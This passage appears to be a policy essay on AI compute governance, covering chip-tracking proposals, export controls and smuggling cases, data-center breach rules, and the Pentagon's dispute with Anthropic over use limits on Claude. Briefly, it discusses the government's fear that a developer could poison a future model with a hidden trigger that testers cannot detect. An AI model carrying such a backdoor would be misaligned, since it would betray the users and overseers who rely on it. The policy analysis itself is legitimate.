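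The method needs servers in the right places, and it can't determine which country a chip is in when the chip is near a border. A chip in northern Vietnam might be 150 kilometers from China, and a detour in the cable route could add more than that to the estimated distance. Someone also has to decide what happens when a chip stops responding, since it may have been moved to China or a technician may have unplugged it.

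In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its commercial worry is easier to understand than the technical one, because Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about possible tracking features in its H20 chip, and other governments may also dislike hardware that reports to an American server.

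Inspections avoid that objection but are easier to cheat. The version of the bill that a House committee approved in March lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a company warned of an inspection can move evidence elsewhere before the auditors arrive. A smuggler can also borrow servers to fill empty racks. Random visits on short notice would help against both tactics.

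Location checks don't detect remote use. A chip that sits legally in Malaysia will pass every location check while a company in Beijing rents it, so the government also needs rules for companies that rent chips remotely.

### Terms for American chips abroad

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a general system for exports to the rest of the world. It would have limited many countries' purchases and made buying easier for data centers that met common security standards. It also created the first export control on the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including the classification for weights. A developer that sends its weights to a data center abroad therefore no longer faces a licensing requirement specific to weights.

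Individual deals have taken its place. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. It said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the terms in full. The administration's export program for complete American AI systems also asks companies to include security measures in their proposals.

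Individually negotiated terms can be tailored to each site, and a buyer that wants next year's chips has a strong reason to respect them. But outsiders can't tell whether the Emirati terms are stricter than the Saudi ones, or whether either would stop a spy from copying model weights. The terms also seem to focus on keeping chips and computing power from China. Iran's drones showed in March 2026 that overseas data centers can also face physical attack, which promises about customers don't prevent.

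### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Chip smuggling is the clearest evidence of gaps in the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggled sales. Criminal cases also suggest that the trade is large. In December 2025, prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

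The most prominent suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. Johnson cites reports that it bought $12 billion of AI chips through deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department didn't blacklist the company until November 2026.

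Seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are now on the Entity List, and officials will by default deny license applications to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing is based on a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that any took place. That low standard lets the government act without proving a crime. But the listing came two years after the investigation began, long enough for a cluster to train several generations of models.

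### Less computing now, a stronger rival later?

The controls seem to have limited China's computing power. Buyers pay smugglers a premium for chips, which they would not do if the chips were freely available. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The United States had about five times China's high-end AI capacity in 2025, although richer investors and an earlier start also contributed. It is too early to judge the remote-access rule. The bureau gave no figure for how much computing the rule targets, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so outsiders will have trouble measuring its success.

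The main argument against the controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's less mature software. If it can't buy them, its engineers fix Huawei's software and its purchases help fund Huawei's next chip. Nvidia has made this argument for years. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of China's market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

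Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban removes a million imported accelerators a year, and that demand from buyers who can no longer import lets Chinese factories raise their annual output by 150,000 comparable chips each year. China would need almost seven years to make up the annual loss and would have several million fewer accelerators in the meantime, but it would then have a chip industry that might never have grown so large without the ban. Whether the ban was worthwhile depends on how important those seven years were. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 will accept the trade, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades may not.

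Export controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's products, but the growth rate in this example depends on separate controls on lithography machines and memory, which limit how many Huawei can make. Strict chip controls with loose equipment controls would be the worst combination for Washington, because Chinese factories would have both the customers and the tools. This is the best argument for the MATCH Act, which requires cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies would lose the sales.

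Selling China more American chips might not stop it from replacing them with domestic ones either. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls. In 2025, after Washington reopened some sales, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Beijing appears to want domestic suppliers whatever the United States does. American policy probably has more effect on how fast China gets them than on whether it tries.

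### One breach in three places

Suppose an American company runs three 40-megawatt data centers, in Virginia, near London and in Frankfurt, and rents accelerators to banks and AI developers. An intruder uses a maintenance contractor's login to enter the management plane, copies a developer's model weights and then switches off the cooling, which takes all three sites down for two hours. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the security team works out what happened. No personal data is involved, so privacy laws don't apply.

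Assume that Britain's bill has taken effect in its current form and that CISA's rule has taken effect as drafted in 2024 and covers the company. The operator's obligations would look like this:

| | Virginia | London | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security required before the breach | No general duty | Appropriate and proportionate measures | A list of measures, including supplier security and backups |
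| By Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Nothing | First notice to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Early warning to the German authorities |
| By Thursday, 9 a.m. | Report to CISA | Full report | Fuller notification |
| A month later | Updates if important facts change | Whatever the regulator asks for | Final report |
| Telling customers | As contracts require | Required for those likely to suffer | Required where appropriate |
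| Largest penalty | No set fine, but a court can enforce a subpoena | £17 million or 4% of turnover | €10 million or 2% of turnover |

If the company had worldwide sales of €5 billion, the maximum fine would be the equivalent of €200 million in Britain and €100 million under the European minimum. A regulator would normally reserve the maximum for a company that had ignored warnings.

The Virginia column is nearly empty until CISA's rule takes effect, though other American rules may apply. A listed company must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. If the intruder reached protected Pentagon data, the operator's contract would require it to report within 72 hours. Purchasing conditions can therefore already require reporting that the general law does not.

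The developer whose weights were stolen must separately report the breach to the EU's AI Office within five days if its model is among the most capable on the European market and it has signed the code of practice. California requires a report on stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury, so the developer might not have to report the theft to the state.

American export law would also apply to the chips in Europe. If the investigation showed that a large tenant in London or Frankfurt secretly belonged to a Chinese company, the operator would need an American license to keep serving it above the limit. The new rule would probably not apply in Virginia, since those chips never left the United States.

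After the intrusion, the British and German authorities could inspect the company and order it to change how contractors log in. CISA could demand a missing report and offer advice, but it could not order the company to close the account the intruder had used to get in.

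## Who controls privately owned AI once it is called strategic

Security rules govern how owners protect their AI systems, but owners still decide whom to serve and on what terms. Once officials call those systems strategic, some conclude that the state should make these decisions too. The question went to court in 2026, after the Pentagon cut the developer Anthropic out of its supply chain for refusing to drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude.

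### From dependence to direction

Americans depend on farms far more than on AI, yet the government doesn't tell farmers whom to sell to. There are many farms, so no single farmer's refusal can leave the country hungry. The argument from "the nation depends on this" to "the state should direct it" needs at least four more premises:

1. Users can't switch to another supplier in time.
2. The owner, left alone, is likely to make choices that harm the country.
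3. Milder measures, such as a second contract or a legal duty, wouldn't prevent the harm.
4. The state would choose better, and someone could stop it if it abused the power.

For AI, the strength of these premises depends on the decision. The second premise is strong for security, since developers bear only part of the harm from a theft. It is weaker for the choice of customers. A bank can usually change models within weeks, while a military unit may need months to get a new one approved for classified work. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish for uses such as surveillance, where people disagree about what a good decision would be.

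Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) compares AI with wartime railroads, steel and telecommunications. The United States depended on all three, but the government treated them differently. It ran the railroads from the end of 1917 until 1920, then gave them back. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. AT&T ran most of the telephone network as a regulated private monopoly until 1984.

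### Three models of control

| | Private asset with security duties | Utility or public capacity | Defense asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A company | A regulated company, or the government | A company under state secrecy rules |
| Who decides how people may use it | The company and its customers | A regulator, or the agency that owns it | The company, subject to government vetoes |
| Main cost to the public | Inspections and advice | Public data centers and skilled staff | Vetting, secrecy and slower research |
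| Main weakness | The owner can refuse to serve | Public systems may lag behind private ones | Outsiders can't check the work |

Britain's planned data center law follows the first model, since it would regulate operators' security but not their choice of customers. Critical infrastructure status in the United States would impose even fewer requirements on operators.

The fullest statement of the second model is *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal. They reject the idea that the United States must rely on a few dominant companies to beat China. Under their "public AI" model, the government would build its own data centers, train models on them, organize public data and hire the people to do this work. It would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities, to keep markets competitive and prevent abuses of power.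 They particularly emphasize hiring, because an agency with its own engineers can also tell when a contractor is overcharging.

An agency that owned a good enough model wouldn't need a vendor's permission to use it. But a $30 billion cluster loses roughly 60 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic each year. The existing federal program for giving researchers computing power was still a small pilot when the paper appeared, and the paper treated it as not truly public. The government could instead own only enough capacity to run open-weight models and train specialized ones, which would cost much less and still give agencies a fallback.

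Utility regulation would move a dispute like Anthropic's to a public hearing. Utilities usually have to serve every customer on published terms. A developer under that duty couldn't turn away a lawful military customer unless the regulator had approved the restriction, and the military couldn't demand special terms in private.

The third model treats the most capable AI like a nuclear facility. Arnold (2025) proposes three tiers in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and test for safety, while the state enforced secrecy around sensitive items such as weights and new architectures. High-risk models would need government-audited data centers and staff with federal clearances, and the models and the methods for building them would become state secrets. The thresholds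 would depend on abilities such as strategic planning, acting without supervision and keeping goals under pressure.

Arnold, who has also written about the harm excessive secrecy does, is right that transparency can't stop Chinese spies. But the comparison with nuclear facilities works better for a model still in the laboratory than for one on sale, because a developer earns its money by letting millions of people query its model, while a weapons plant has no public customers. The proposal leaves companies in private hands, but a government that could withdraw an engineer's clearance or close a site would have great influence over what the company agreed to sell.

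### Two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The national security version had looser terms than the commercial one. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and support for offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then a two-year contract in July 2025.

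In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

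On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

One threat would have forced Anthropic to work for the military, and the other would have barred it from doing so. They weren't strictly contradictory, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but together they look more like bargaining pressure than an assessment of a particular danger.

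Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed the military up to six months to phase out Claude. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.

### The military's case and the company's

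A commander has to know before an operation whether the software will work. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The military would not have time to make that call during a missile attack.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised questions about whether the company would disable its software.

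Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military decisions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

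Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering, because once it delivers a model to a military system, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The two limits existed only in the contract. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company had no objection to the operation.

In court, the government then stopped relying on the danger that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation and warned instead that the company might poison a future version. That worry has some basis, because testers can't reliably find a hidden trigger. But it applies to every developer, and the California court noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only distrust of Anthropic in particular.

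Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to stop buying from a supplier it distrusts. Hegseth said other vendors had raised no such concerns, which means Anthropic's refusal alone could do little to limit surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could do far more by passing a law. Until it does, a seller's refusal is a weak check, and the Pentagon's response could discourage other sellers from refusing.

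### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court.

| | Section 3252 (first enacted in 2011) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
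| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by 2 to 1 |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin held that Section 3252 targets covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, by using one from Michael, the negotiator. The law required the Pentagon to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, and the court found no sign that it had. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract on March 4, a day after the formal determination.

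Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin granted an injunction but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit majority read the 2018 law much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to grant. On that reading, Anthropic does both, because it shapes Claude's behavior through training and its terms withhold certain uses. Its good intentions made no difference, since the law, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority accepted that Anthropic might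 have no kill switch, but said the military would need new versions and couldn't use AI that remained "trapped in amber."

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" in the statute, she concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described different threats.

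Henderson's reading seems better suited to ordinary software contracts, which are full of limits on use. If withholding a function counts as denying it, a cloud company that caps a customer's usage also "denies" something, and only the secretary's judgment separates a normal license from a national security risk. The majority answers that judges should defer to the military on such risks. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in court and fears that the ruling will make commercial companies wary of defense work.

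The courts also disagreed about free speech. The majority relied on the timeline, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing any military business, and the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed. Lin relied on the government's own words, including Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk.

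The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but contractors can use Claude for unrelated business, and civilian agencies don't have to obey the president's ban. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label during the case, it called the harm "relatively contained," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

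Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former defense secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

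### What the June directive asks of suppliers

In June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, President Trump signed a directive on AI in national security that addresses the same fear. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must ensure that, without prior approval, nobody, including the supplier, can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Because the duty falls on agencies, they would have to pass it on to suppliers through contracts.

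According to Lin's account of how Claude works on military systems, Anthropic already met this requirement because it can't change a model after delivery. A company that serves the military from its own cloud would have to start getting permission before replacing a model, and perhaps before tightening a filter. That protects an operation from unexpected changes, but it could delay a repair. Contracts should therefore name an official with the authority to approve fixes for dangerous flaws at any hour.

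The directive, as the White House summarizes it, doesn't tell suppliers which uses they must allow. A contract term against mass surveillance doesn't disable or modify anything, although the D.C. Circuit might say it denies a function. The "any lawful use" clause comes from Hegseth's own January 2026 instructions for military AI contracts.

The directive also tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, and it blames a Biden-era memorandum for dependence on single vendors. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. With eight suppliers, one company's refusal matters much less, which weakens the case for compelling any of them. The government would also build high-security computing facilities for future systems, which is a step toward the defense-asset model, but its security partnerships with developers remain voluntary.

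### Incumbents and rescues

Calling AI strategic could have effects well beyond military contracts, including entrenching the largest companies, which can more easily afford security requirements. A security program that costs $200 million a year equals 1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 40 percent for one with $500 million. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that relying on national champions poses considerable risks to national security itself.

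Officials previewed the government's unpublished framework for reviewing new models only to invited companies, which is a documented example of unequal access. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small companies by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend billions on training. Strategic importance doesn't always protect an incumbent, since Anthropic was one of the leading developers when Hegseth moved against it.

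Lenders might also assume that the government will never let a strategic company fail. They would then charge it less interest, and the company could borrow more and take greater risks. The government has already used public money to support a struggling company partly for strategic reasons. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of promised support for Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. That November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for financing AI chips. She soon said the company wasn't seeking one, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI.

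Critical infrastructure status doesn't entitle anyone to a rescue, and the state can protect a service without saving the provider's shareholders. When the telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, its network kept carrying traffic while creditors took losses. An AI developer's data centers could keep running too, but the government would need to plan who holds the model weights during the bankruptcy and how to pay the staff who keep them secure.

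### Local review and open research

A county that objects to a data center's noise or water use may find it harder to refuse the project if the federal government calls the site vital to national security. Executive Order 14318, the 2025 order on data center permits, cited national security in directing agencies to look for projects they could exempt from detailed environmental review. The order left local zoning in place, so counties can still refuse.

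Supporters of faster permits reply that capacity is scarce and that delay harms security too. But environmental review can also improve security, because officials who ask where a site will get its water may discover a weak point that its owner overlooked. Officials can publish total water use and emissions while withholding the layout of pumps, fuel tanks and substations.

Secrecy could do more damage to research. Under Arnold's plan, a university laboratory might be unable to study a leading training method because it was a state secret. The United States tried something similar in the 1990s, when it regulated encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a license to publish his own encryption code, sued in 1995. Courts sided with him, and by 2000 the government had substantially loosened the rules. Strong encryption now protects online banking, so a lasting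 restriction would have been harmful.

A model's weights can be dangerous even when the research behind them is harmless, so a narrow rule could keep the weights of the most capable models secret and leave most papers free to circulate. Methods are a harder case because they are what researchers most need to share and what a well-funded rival most wants.

### Making the sites into targets

A government that announces that its power depends on a few buildings also identifies targets for its enemies. Iran justified its attacks on Amazon's data centers by citing the centers' alleged military role, so the attacks are better evidence of the danger of military use than of the danger of being labeled strategic.

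The laws of war apply a similar test. A building becomes a lawful target when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, whether or not its owner's government calls it strategic. If a commercial data center runs a bank's payments and an army's targeting software on the same machines, an attack aimed at the software also puts the bank's customers at risk.

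Moving military work to separate facilities would reduce that risk, and the June directive's high-security sites could help if they take that work out of commercial buildings. But the sites might also alarm a rival that can't see what happens inside and fears a sudden military advantage. Governments could reduce that danger by telling one another what such sites are for, though a rival would have little reason to believe them without a way to check.
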